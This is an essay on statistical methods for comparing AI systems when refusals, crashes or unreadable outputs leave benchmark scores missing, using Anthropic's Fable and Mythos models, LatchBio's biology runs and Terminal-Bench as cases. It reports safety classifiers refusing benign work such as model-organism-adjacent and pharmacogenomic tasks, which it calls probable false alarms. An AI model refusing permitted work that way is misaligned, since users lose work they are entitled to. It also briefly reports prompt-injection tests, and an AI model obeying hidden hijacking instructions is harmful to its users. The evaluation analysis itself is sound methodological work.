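Anthropic also tested Mythos 5, which has the same weights with those safeguards relaxed, on the same benchmark. It scored 94.1%, averaged over five runs. With the safeguards on, the model scored 55.6% when refusals counted as wrong, 93.2% with a fallback, and at least 89% on the questions it answered. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by almost 40 points when refusals counted as wrong, but by only about one point for a user with the fallback switched on.

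The one-point loss is a rough figure because it compares results from two evaluators. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, both ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but Vals AI got 80.5% and Anthropic got 84.3%. Differences in set-up alone can evidently change a score by almost four points.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the rule for handling refused tasks changed the size of the gap but not its direction. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. On the tasks that Fable completed itself, it passed 22.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8%. On the tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. With the diverted tasks included, the composite score was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5, so the gap doubled from one point to two. These figures are not fully consistent, because diverting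 35% of tasks would have given a composite of about 21.0%. The refusal rate and the pass rates probably cover different sets of tasks or attempts.

Leaving out the fallback's answers can also hide failures that matter to customers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), by a software blogger, discusses Anthropic's tests of whether attackers could hijack Fable 5.1 with hidden instructions. In one test with a strong attacker, 64% of requests went to a fallback, and every successful attack came through a fallback's answer rather than one of Fable's own 2,826. An evaluator who kept only Fable's answers would report no successful attacks, which is accurate for Fable but misleading for the product.

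### What the safeguards cost in score

Since Fable and Mythos have the same weights, the gap between their scores estimates the cost of the safeguards that differ. Anthropic has published both scores for several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Version | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
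| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 5 | 95.5% | 95.0% | 0.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5 | 45% | 42% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |

On most of these benchmarks, the score lost to refusals is close to zero. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal, after which Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task. If Fable did as well as Mythos on the other trials, the whole 3.7-point gap came from the trials with refusals, and the pass rate on those trials must have fallen by about 18 points (3.7 / 0.209).

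Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores with standard errors of 1.6 to 2 points. Mythos 5.1 attempted each of the benchmark's 66 tasks 10 times, and Fable 5.1 attempted each 15 times. paddo's conclusion from these standard errors that the 5.1-point gap is real is a little premature. The standard errors are about what the formula gives if every attempt is treated as a separate question, since √(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) is 1.9 points. Taken at face value, they put the gap at about 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.04. A paired test on the 66 per-task differences would be better. Its p-value could be smaller, because pairing removes the variation in task difficulty that the two configurations share, or larger, because repeated attempts at 66 tasks carry less information than 660 different tasks.

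In a launch-page footnote quoted by paddo, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The benchmark covers subjects such as computational biology, computer-aided design and formal proofs, so many of these interventions were probably false alarms, and the current safeguards may lower the score less. The footnote doesn't specify whether a blocked task went to a fallback or scored zero. paddo assumes a fallback, but also quotes a line from the system card about two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, on which Fable "scored a zero" wherever the safeguards intervened. The gap could therefore represent the loss to a customer with a fallback or to one without.

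The safeguards lower scores much more on the tasks they are meant to cover. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers send those tasks to Opus. That implies the safeguards lower the score by roughly 38 points with the fallback to Opus. For its launch post, Anthropic ran cybersecurity evaluations with blocking instead of the fallback, and Fable made no progress on them.

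These benchmark effects don't carry over to everyday use. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, whereas 74% of the SRE Bench tasks needed one with Fable 5.1. The definition of the target difference therefore has to specify both the population of questions and the rule for refusals.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes the same arrangement for the newest version, in which both systems share one underlying model and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. When version 5 came out, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* for both configurations' scores on every benchmark, along with the percentage of questions that triggered a safeguard. Those three numbers would show how often the safeguards were triggered and how much they lowered the scores. For a paired t-test,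 evaluators would also need the results for each question.

### When zero-scoring is fair

Zero-scoring gives every system a score on every question, so comparisons among three or more systems can't be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It also stops a system from gaining by declining hard questions, which was one of Xun and colleagues' reasons for using it in JMed48k. Suppose a system answers only the 400 easiest of 1,000 questions and gets 380 right. Its accuracy is 95% on the questions it answered and 38% with zero-scoring. Comparing it with another system on the same 400 questions removes part of the advantage, because the other system gets the easy questions too, but the first system still avoids being tested on the remaining 600.

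Scoring refusals as zero also avoids guessing what the refused answers would have been. The FDA text makes this point about composite strategies in general, and adds that a score given for failure should meaningfully reflect the patient's lack of benefit. Zero is a reasonable score when a developer needs working code and gets a refusal.

In other settings a refusal is better than a wrong answer, because the user knows to look elsewhere. On factual questions without access to sources, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Zero-scoring would put Mythos 5.1 ahead, since only correct answers count. It was slightly behind on Anthropic's net accuracy score, which also accounts for wrong answers, though the difference was within the margin of error. On a multiple-choice test with four options, zero-scoring also puts a system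 that refuses every question below one that guesses at random, which gets about 25%.

Scoring refusals as zero gives the wrong number when the goal is to compare ability, as the GPQA scores show. The resulting p-value may be valid for the difference in delivered answers, but it is weak evidence of which model is better at science.

It is harder to justify scoring a crash as zero when the evaluator caused it, whichever of the four targets is used. Suppose systems A and B each answer 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, and on 20% of the questions one is right and the other is wrong. A network failure on the evaluator's side then loses a random 5% of B's answers. If the missing answers are scored as zero, B's expected accuracy falls to 66.5%, and the t-test finds a significant difference about 65% of the time, instead of the 5% expected for equally good systems.

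An evaluator can avoid this by handling each cause of missing scores separately, as the clinical-trial guideline allows. The evaluator can mark a refusal wrong or give it the fallback's score, but leave the score missing or rerun the question after a crash on the evaluator's side. It is still fair to give a zero for a crash caused by the system's own code. The evaluator then needs assumptions only about the scores that are still missing.

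## When does a t-test on the complete pairs give a valid p-value?

An evaluator may want to know what the mean difference between two systems over all the questions would be if no scores were missing. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) uses this target for classifiers that may decline to make a prediction, and treats the score a classifier would have received on a declined question as existing but hidden. The complete-pairs test drops every question with a missing score. Its p-value is valid for this target if the average difference between the systems is the same on the dropped questions as on the remaining ones.

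### What the test compares with zero

The complete-pairs test applies the usual formula to the questions with R = 1. If the loss of one question has no bearing on the others, the complete pairs are independent draws from a narrower population, made up of the questions on which both systems get a score. The null hypothesis it tests is therefore

E[D given R = 1] = 0

where E stands for the average over the population. With enough complete pairs, the p-value is valid for the claim that the systems are equally accurate on the questions both of them answer, whatever caused the gaps.

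The evaluator here wants to test a different claim, E[D] = 0. Amro, Pauly and Ramosaj (2019), in *Asymptotic based bootstrap approach for matched pairs with missingness in a single-arm*, warn that deleting incomplete pairs can bias the estimated mean, and a short derivation gives the size of the bias. Since R is 1 for a complete pair and 0 otherwise, the mean of D among complete pairs is E[D × R] / P(R = 1). The covariance of D and R is E[D × R] − E[D] × P(R = 1). Dividing the covariance by P(R = 1) gives

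E[D given R = 1] − E[D] = Cov(D, R) / P(R = 1)

The covariance is positive when system A does better, relative to B, on the questions that survive than on the ones that drop out. The same bias can be written in a form that is easier to work with:

bias = share of questions dropped × (mean D on complete pairs − mean D on dropped questions)

An evaluator knows the share of questions dropped and the mean D on the complete pairs, but not the mean D on the dropped questions, because each of those is missing at least one score.

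Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses this identity to study surveys, with R recording whether a person responded. Meng calls it a trivial variation of one that Hartley and Ross used in 1954 to bound the bias of ratio estimators. It is plain algebra, so it holds for any list of questions and any cause of missing scores. Meng's version splits the bias into three factors:

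bias = correlation between D and R × √(share dropped / share kept) × sd(D)

Of the three, only the correlation depends on which questions are missing, and the bias is zero whenever the correlation is zero.

### When dropping questions does no harm

If scores are missing completely at random (MCAR), R is unrelated to everything about the question, including D, so the covariance is zero and the complete-pairs test is valid. The evaluator loses only precision; for example, dropping 150 of 1,000 questions at random makes the standard error about 8% larger.

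The test gives a valid p-value if D is uncorrelated with R, which means that the average gap between the systems is the same on complete pairs as on dropped questions. This condition is weaker than MCAR because it allows the individual scores to be strongly related to R.

For example, suppose a test has 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. System A's accuracy is 82% on the easy questions and 62% on the hard ones, and system B's is 80% and 60%. A then refuses 150 of the hard questions, regardless of whether its answers would have been right. Among the 850 complete pairs, A's accuracy is 80.8%, compared with 78% on the full test, and B's is 78.8%, compared with 76%. Both figures are 2.8 points too high, but the difference between them is still two points because A leads by two points on both kinds of question.

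Pairing therefore lets a system refuse hard questions without distorting the comparison, as long as the gap between the systems is the same on hard and easy questions. In this example, an accuracy that a developer reports for one system alone would be wrong, and so would a comparison of A's accuracy on the questions it answered with B's accuracy on all of them.

Medical researchers have a similar result for treatments. Choi, Dekkers and le Cessie (2018), in *A comparison of different methods to handle missing data*, simulated studies in which half of the patients lacked a value for one background characteristic, and then dropped those patients. The treatment's average effect was zero in every simulation. In one set of simulations, the treatment also had no effect on any individual patient, and no unrecorded characteristic influenced both who got the treatment and how they fared. The mean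 estimate from a weighted analysis then stayed within 0.02 of zero, whatever determined which values were missing. In a second set, the only change was that the effect varied with the characteristic, helping some patients and harming others, and the results were different:

| How values went missing | Mean estimated effect (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| Completely at random | −0.003 |
| More often when a second, recorded characteristic was high | −0.20 |
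| More often when the missing value itself was high | −0.41 |

The individual effects had a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.41 is large. The patients who benefited most from the treatment were the most likely to be dropped, which made the treatment look harmful.

These simulations were missing some background data on patients, whereas an AI evaluation is missing some outcomes. Choi and colleagues caution that a uniform effect no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate when outcomes are missing for reasons related to their values. Likewise, a uniform difference between the systems across subjects and difficulty levels protects the comparison from bias if refusals depend only on the question, but not if they depend on whether the answer would have been right.

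### Refused biology questions

Now suppose the gap isn't even. A test has 800 general questions and 200 biology questions. System A is slightly better on the general questions, and system B is clearly better on biology:

| | Questions | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A minus B | Complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 800 | 82% | 80% | +2 points | 800 |
| Biology | 200 | 62% | 70% | −8 points | 50 |
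| All | 1,000 | 78% | 78% | 0 | 850 |

Overall, the systems are equally accurate, so the null hypothesis is true. A's safety classifier blocks 150 of the 200 biology questions, regardless of whether A would have answered them correctly, so the 50 that remain are typical of all 200.

The expected difference among the complete pairs is (800 × 2 − 50 × 8) / 850, or +1.4 points. The bias formula gives the same figure. The classifier removes 15% of the questions, and the expected difference is 9.4 points higher on the questions that remain (+1.4) than on those it removes (−8), so the bias is 15% of 9.4, or 1.4 points. A appears better because its refusals removed most of the questions on which it was worse.

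If the systems disagree on 20% of the complete pairs, the standard deviation of D is about 0.447, and the standard error with 850 pairs is about 1.5 points. The t-statistic then varies around 0.92, whereas it would vary around zero if the null hypothesis held among the complete pairs. It falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 15% of the time, so the false-positive rate is three times the intended 5%. Nearly all of these false positives favour A, so the test wrongly declares A the better system about 15% of the time, compared with about 2.5% for a valid test.

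The same bias can also hide a real difference. If A's accuracy were 1.4 points lower on both kinds of question, B would be 1.4 points better overall, but the complete pairs would show no difference on average.

The refusals in this example are missing at random (MAR), because they depend only on the subject, which the evaluator knows for every question. MAR is not enough to make the complete-pairs test valid, because the subject can affect both the chance of a refusal and the gap between the systems, as it does here. *Is using multiple imputation better than complete case analysis*, a simulation study of clinical trials with yes-or-no outcomes, found that dropping patients with missing outcomes generally left the estimated difference unbiased under MAR as well as under MCAR. That finding can't hold for every MAR pattern, including the one in this example.

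Refusals like these are not MCAR, even though they have nothing to do with whether the answer would have been right. A refusal is MCAR only if it is unrelated to the question as well as to the answer. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals alongside exceeded rate limits as causes of MCAR data, though it also simulates questions that trigger safety mechanisms as a case of missing not at random (MNAR). When refusals depend on a recorded feature such as the subject, the evaluator can at least correct for this by weighting.

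### Why more questions make it worse

With ten times as many questions and the same pattern of refusals, the false-positive rate rises from 15% to about 83%:

| Questions | Complete pairs | Bias | Standard error | Average t | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 1.4 points | 4.8 points | 0.3 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 850 | 1.4 points | 1.5 points | 0.9 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 1.4 points | 0.48 points | 2.9 | 83% |
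| 100,000 | 85,000 | 1.4 points | 0.15 points | 9.2 | Almost 100% |

The bias depends on which kinds of question drop out, and a longer test drops the same kinds in the same proportions, so adding questions doesn't reduce it. The standard error does shrink, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs, so a larger test estimates the wrong difference, +1.4 points, more precisely. With 100 questions, the p-value is nearly valid only because the test is too imprecise to detect a 1.4-point difference, real or spurious.

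Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. Even a correlation this small means that answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

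In the biology example, the correlation between D and R is about 0.075. Adding more questions can't reduce the typical error of the estimate below the 1.4-point bias. A random sample of about 1,000 questions with no missing scores would give as accurate an estimate as a test of a million questions with these refusals.

Meng's three-factor formula also leads to a rule of thumb. If D varies about as much among the complete pairs as it does overall, then

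bias in standard errors ≈ correlation between D and R × √(number of dropped questions)

With 150 dropped questions, this is 0.075 × 12.2, or 0.92, as before. A bias of 0.3 standard errors raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 6%, which most evaluators could accept. To keep the bias below 0.3 standard errors, the correlation has to be below about 0.025 when 150 questions are missing, or about 0.095 when 10 are missing. Because the number of missing questions matters and not just the percentage, losing 1% of a 100,000-question benchmark can distort a p-value more than losing 10% of a 500-question one.

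An evaluator can't estimate the correlation from the complete pairs. As Meng notes for surveys, everyone in the sample has R = 1, so the sample contains no direct information about how respondents differ from non-respondents. The evaluator has to argue instead from the causes of the missing scores, or find out how much the conclusion depends on them.

The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests language models' predictions of people's answers, did the latter. Its main paired comparison used only the items on which both conditions produced a valid answer. A second analysis covered all the items for the same 430 people and let each missing error take any value from 0 to 1. The main examples of improvement still held, but several conclusions about which condition was better became weaker, including the finding that one model, Mistral, had got worse.

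### When wrong answers go missing

The bias can be much larger when missing scores depend on the answers themselves. Suppose systems A and B are each right on 70% of questions, independently of each other. Every answer gets a score except half of A's wrong ones. This might happen if A is a coding agent that tends to run out of time on tasks it is failing, or a model that declines to answer when it is unsure.

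Of every 100 questions, A answers 70 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and the other 15 have no score. A's accuracy on the complete pairs is 70 / 85, or 82.4%. B's accuracy on them is still 70%, because A's mistakes are unrelated to B's. A therefore appears 12.4 points more accurate than B, even though both systems have a true accuracy of 70%.

As in the biology example, 15% of the pairs are missing, but the bias is almost nine times as large. The complete-pairs test rejects the null hypothesis almost every time with 1,000 questions and about half the time with 100. These scores are MNAR, and A has no advantage on any kind of question, so splitting the questions by subject or difficulty wouldn't reveal the problem.

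Real systems tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the bias smaller. When one of A's wrong answers is missing, B probably got that question wrong too, so dropping it also raises B's accuracy on the remaining questions. If the systems have the same accuracy and only A's correctness affects which scores are missing, the bias is 12.4 points multiplied by one minus the correlation between their scores. For correlations from 0.3 to 0.7, the range Anthropic gives for frontier models, the bias would be between 3.7 and 8.6 points. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 6.2 points, and a test with 1,000 questions still gives a false positive about 99% of the time.

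If half of B's wrong answers also went missing, in the same way as A's, the bias in the difference would disappear, even though the scores would still be MNAR. In the example with independent scores, both systems would appear to be 82.4% accurate, which is too high, but the expected difference would be zero, as it should be.

### Systems that could trade places

That example is one case of a general exception. Whatever the reason for the missing scores, the complete-pairs test is valid if swapping the two systems would not change the distribution of the data.

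To prove it, let A and B be the two scores on a question, including any that go missing. Let M_A be 1 if A is available and 0 if it is missing, and define M_B likewise for B. Suppose that (A, B, M_A, M_B) has the same joint distribution as (B, A, M_B, M_A).

1. A question is a complete pair when both scores are available, so R = M_A × M_B. Swapping the systems leaves R unchanged.
2. Swapping the systems turns D = A − B into B − A, which is −D.
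3. Therefore (D, R) has the same joint distribution as (−D, R).
4. Among questions with R = 1, D has the same distribution as −D. It is symmetric around zero, so its mean is zero.

The argument holds even if both systems refuse biology questions, crash on long prompts or time out on tasks they are failing. Scores can be missing for any reason, provided that both systems lose them in the same way. For right-or-wrong scores, the argument implies that a complete pair on which only A is right is exactly as likely as one on which only B is right.

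Symmetry also allows an exact test, the sign-flip permutation test. The evaluator keeps the complete pairs, sets the sign of each D by a fair coin flip, recalculates t, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which t is at least as far from zero as the original t. This works because a symmetric D of any given size is equally likely to be positive or negative.

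The t-test is an approximation to this procedure. Pinelis, in *Student's t-Test Without Symmetry Conditions*, sets out the connection, which is due to the statistician Bradley Efron. Let S be the sum of the differences divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

t = √((n − 1) / n) × S / √(1 − S² / n)

so t rises whenever S rises. Flipping signs changes the top of S but not the bottom. Ranking the repetitions by t is therefore the same as ranking them by the sum of the differences. With right-or-wrong scores, S is the ratio on which McNemar's test is based, and the sign-flip test is the exact version of McNemar's test, which gave almost the same p-value as the t-test in the first worked example.

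### What a rejection means under the stronger null

This exception requires a stronger null hypothesis than equal average accuracy. The two systems also have to be interchangeable in everything that affects their scores and which scores are missing, including how often they refuse, which questions they refuse and how refusals relate to wrong answers.

Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, draw a similar distinction between a sharp null hypothesis, that a treatment has no effect on anyone, and a weak one, that its effects average out to zero. Tests that reshuffle the treatment labels are exact for the sharp hypothesis, but for the weak one they can produce too many false positives, even in large samples, unless the researcher chooses the test statistic carefully. Wu and Ding recommend a statistic that divides by an estimated standard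 error, as t does. This doesn't remove bias from missing scores, though, so the t-test can still give an invalid p-value when the systems are equally accurate on average but not interchangeable.

In the example where half of A's wrong answers went missing, the test rejected the null hypothesis almost every time. Those rejections are all false positives if the null hypothesis is that the systems are equally accurate, but they are all correct if it is that the systems are interchangeable, because only A's scores go missing. An evaluator can't tell from a small p-value whether the systems differ in accuracy, in refusals or in both.

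This is good enough for some purposes, such as checking whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has changed anything. If it hasn't, the original and the compressed model refuse the same kinds of question, so dropping incomplete pairs can't cause excess false positives. The evaluator still has to run both with the same safeguards, time limits, retry rules and grader. In a set-up like Artificial Analysis's, where proprietary models have classifiers and locally run open-weight models don't, refusals alone could lead the test to reject the hypothesis of no change.

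### The same result in randomized experiments

Heng, Zhang and Feng (2023), in *Design-Based Causal Inference with Missing Outcomes*, prove a closely related result for randomized experiments. They treat each participant's possible outcomes as fixed, so only the treatment assignment is random. Their main assumption is that the treatment can affect which outcomes are missing only by affecting the outcomes themselves. This allows people with bad outcomes to drop out more often, and it allows unrecorded characteristics to affect who drops out.

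Under this assumption, if the treatment has no effect on anyone's outcome, it also has no effect on who drops out. The observed data, including the blanks, would then have been the same under any other assignment. The researcher can therefore reshuffle the treatment labels according to the original design and see how unusual the actual result is. The p-value is exact for any sample size, apart from a small error from using a limited number of reshuffles.

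In an experiment on matched pairs, a coin flip decides which member of each pair gets the treatment. Reshuffling the labels then means swapping them within pairs, and each swap flips the sign of that pair's difference. An AI evaluation doesn't randomly assign answers to systems, so the assumption that the systems are interchangeable has to justify the sign flips instead.

Heng and colleagues' method fills in missing outcomes instead of dropping them. A researcher can use any prediction model for this, even a poor one, but has to fill in the outcomes again after every reshuffle of the labels, because the predictions depend on them. In simulations with half of the outcomes missing, doing so kept the false-positive rate at 5%, while filling in the outcomes only once, before reshuffling, pushed it well above 5%.

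The proof does not hold if the treatment affects who drops out in some other way. Heng and colleagues give the example of a trial in which knowing which treatment they are getting affects whether participants stay. A safety classifier attached to only one of two systems causes the same problem, since it can remove that system's scores even when both systems would have given equally good answers.

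Heng and colleagues also show that a valid confidence interval needs a stronger assumption than a valid p-value. They require that the outcomes have no influence on which ones are missing. This is because making an interval involves testing gaps other than zero, and if the gap isn't zero and outcomes affect who drops out, the two groups lose different people.

The complete-pairs test has the correct false-positive rate when the systems are interchangeable, but its estimate of the gap can be wrong when they differ. Suppose A is 74% accurate, B is 70% accurate, their scores are independent, and each system is missing the scores for half of its wrong answers. On the complete pairs, A's expected accuracy is 74 / 87, or 85.1%, and B's is 70 / 85, or 82.4%. The gap appears to be 2.7 points instead of 4, so a confidence interval would be centred on the wrong value.

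Similarly, according to *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, dropping incomplete records generally biases a linear regression if the outcome affects which records are incomplete. The exception is when the outcome is not associated with the variable of interest, which would be the choice of system when comparing two AI systems.

An evaluator can partly check whether two systems are interchangeable from the counts of missing scores alone. If they are interchangeable, each pair with one missing score is equally likely to be missing A's or B's, so the counts should split like fair coin flips. Heng and colleagues note that the number of missing outcomes in the treated group can similarly serve as a test, though it has no power to detect a treatment that changes outcomes without changing who drops out. In the biology example, A's score is missing on 150 questions and B's on none,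 which rules out interchangeable systems. An even split is weaker evidence that the systems are interchangeable, because A might refuse 75 biology questions while B refuses 75 chemistry questions.

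## Do refusals, crashes and unscorable outputs meet those conditions?

Refusals, crashes and unscorable outputs mostly don't meet the conditions. The complete-pairs test requires either that the average gap between the systems be the same on the questions that drop out as on those that remain, or that both systems lose scores in the same way. A brief network outage in a shuffled run usually meets one of these conditions. But refusals depend on the question's topic, crashes often depend on how a system handles a hard task, and unscorable outputs tend to come from particular models on particular kinds of question. A given p-value may still be right, but an evaluator needs evidence that one of the conditions holds before relying on the test.

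### Refusals follow the topic

LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on all of its biology benchmarks when the model came out. Over 10,552 runs, the refusals had a clear pattern. Fable refused every long task and nearly every task on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. It almost always refused questions about pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity, and refused some work with less obvious risks, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug. It seldom refused to write analysis code and never refused questions about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish.

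These refusals are clearly not missing completely at random (MCAR). They bias a comparison with Claude Opus 5 if Fable's lead over Opus differs between the refused topics and the others. LatchBio's examples of Fable doing better mostly involve statistical judgment. In one, Fable identified that samples taken from the same people at different times weren't independent, while Opus treated them as if they were. Fable didn't refuse simple genomic tasks that needed no interpretation, such as counting differences from a reference sequence. If its lead is larger on tasks that need more judgment, and those tasks are the ones it refuses, the complete pairs understate the lead. But Fable might equally have no lead on pathogen biology.

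LatchBio called a numerical comparison of the two models "quite difficult" because Fable attempted fewer problems and the ones it attempted differed in difficulty. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, Fable answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Seven pairs are too few for a t-test, and they include only tasks that the safeguards did not block.

The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Fable refused more often in Pi on every benchmark LatchBio tested, whereas Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. An evaluator who compares Fable with Opus will therefore keep a different set of complete pairs in each harness, and the p-value could change for that reason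 alone.

On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost instantly, which suggests that a classifier blocked the prompt before Fable began. Such refusals depend only on the question. On the other benchmarks, most refusals came after Fable had started work. In the median case it had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands, and in 40% of these runs it had opened a file of raw biological data.

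When a classifier blocks a run partway through, the block can depend on what the model did as well as on what the evaluator asked. A careful run that reads the raw data might trigger the classifier when a hasty guess would not, so the refusals would remove answers that were likely to be right. They could instead remove likely failures, if a struggling model runs more commands and so has more chances to trigger the classifier. LatchBio's figures don't show which happens more. In either case the scores could be missing not at random (MNAR), and knowing each question's topic would not be enough to correct for it.

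Refusals outside biology also depend on the topic, and the topics avoided differ between models. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate political statements on a five-point scale after reading a short description of the user. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the prompts about abortion but only 2.5% of those about the war in Ukraine. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often on Gaza, at 59%, and rarely on climate. A comparison of these two models would lose questions on several subjects, and the lost questions would be far from interchangeable with the remaining ones.

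### Is a safety refusal random because it is external?

*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* nonetheless classes some safety refusals as external failures and therefore treats them as MCAR. Its simulation gives every answer the same chance of being missing, regardless of the question, and varies that chance from 0 to 80%.

But a cause of missing scores can lie outside the model and still depend on the question, as when a safety classifier blocks a response. LatchBio's results differ sharply from a simulation in which every question is equally likely to go unanswered, whether it is about zebrafish or viral escape.

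The paper's harsher MNAR simulation picks questions at random and hides every model's wrong answers to them. A paired t-test on the complete pairs would still give a valid p-value if the two systems are equally accurate. On a picked question, a pair is complete only if both systems were right, so D is zero. The remaining questions are a random sample, so their expected difference is also zero.

If the systems do differ, the apparent gap shrinks. In the first worked example, system A led by 4 points and both systems were right on 62% of questions. Hiding the wrong answers on a random fifth of the questions would reduce the expected gap to 0.8 × 4 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.62), or about 3.5 points. The effect is small because the simulation treats every model alike, unlike a classifier attached to only one of the two systems.

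### Crashes that have nothing to do with the task

Scores lost to a network outage on the evaluator's side are the most likely to be MCAR, but if the questions are ordered by subject, even a short outage may remove most of the chemistry scores. A rate limit on tokens per minute is more likely to stop long requests than short ones, so the scores it removes may not be MCAR even if they look random.

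Sometimes the evaluator can't run certain tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. If the same 23 problems failed to run for both, comparing the two models would not produce extra false positives under the hypothesis that they are interchangeable. A comparison with another company's model that ran all 500 is less reliable, because the 23 missing problems might come from unusually large or awkward software projects, where one of the models could be particularly strong.

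### Crashes that follow from the task

Coding agents also crash because they run out of memory or time. Anthropic's Gian Segato measured how much this matters in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, which used Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Segato ran the same model, harness and tasks under six different limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit at all:

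| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the resources removed almost two thirds of the errors but hardly changed the success rate. Segato's explanation is that most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. If an evaluator leaves such crashes unscored, most of the missing scores would have been zeros, and dropping them biases the comparison in favor of whichever system crashes more.

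Suppose systems A and B are both right on 50% of tasks, their scores have a correlation of 0.5, and A crashes on 5.8% of tasks, all of which it would have failed anyway. B never crashes. Among the complete pairs, the bias gives A an expected lead of about 1.5 points when it should be zero. With 89 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 2.1, the standard error is over 5 points, so the false-positive rate rises only from 5% to about 6%. With 1,000 tasks, the rate rises to about 16%.

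Crashes also depend on how a system approaches a task. One Terminal-Bench task requires a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some systems begin by installing a set of large data-science packages, which can exhaust the memory before they have written any code of their own. A system can instead program the mathematics directly with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. If A tends to install the packages and B tends to use the standard library, a tight memory limit can leave A without a score on a task that suits both systems equally well.

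Resource limits can also lower scores without causing missing ones. When Segato went from three times the recommended resources to no limit, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 percentage points but the success rate rose by almost 4. At least 2 points of that gain must have come from tasks that had not ended in an infrastructure error. Under the tighter limit, those tasks had failed in the ordinary way, and the software records such failures as real scores of zero, which no method for handling missing data can correct. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, because its tasks need fewer resources.

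Time limits raise the same problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, a new limit chosen using Segato's method. Frontier models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or outputs that exceed the maximum length. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and sometimes hit both the time limit and the length limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. In a comparison of those two models, most of the missing scores would therefore be Sonnet's, probably on the tasks where it wrote the most.

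The developers also removed two tasks because models refused them. This reduces the number of missing scores but changes the target difference for all systems, including those that would have answered them.

Evaluators can prevent much of this by giving both systems generous limits on the same hardware and running them over the same period. Segato notes that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day, probably because the API slows under heavy traffic, though nobody has measured this formally. Alternating between the systems would at least spread such slowdowns evenly.

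### Answers the grader can't read

Unscorable outputs vary a great deal between models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company rescored its public leaderboard of AI models. One part of the leaderboard had 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Models had to end each answer with a fixed sentence, and a program extracted the result and compared it with the reference answer. If a model used other words, or put its answer in a box as mathematicians often do, the program could miss the answer and mark it wrong.

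Hugging Face wrote a better program and rescored all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Scores for the Qwen family more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled. Algebra scores rose the most, by 8.27 points. Algebra answers are often sets or matrices that the old program could not handle.

The old leaderboard scored these answers as zero. Leaving them out would not have met the conditions for the complete-pairs test, because the failures depended on both the model family and the type of problem. But an unreadable answer, unlike a refusal, can still be graded. An evaluator who has saved the text can recover the missing score by fixing the grading program and running it again.

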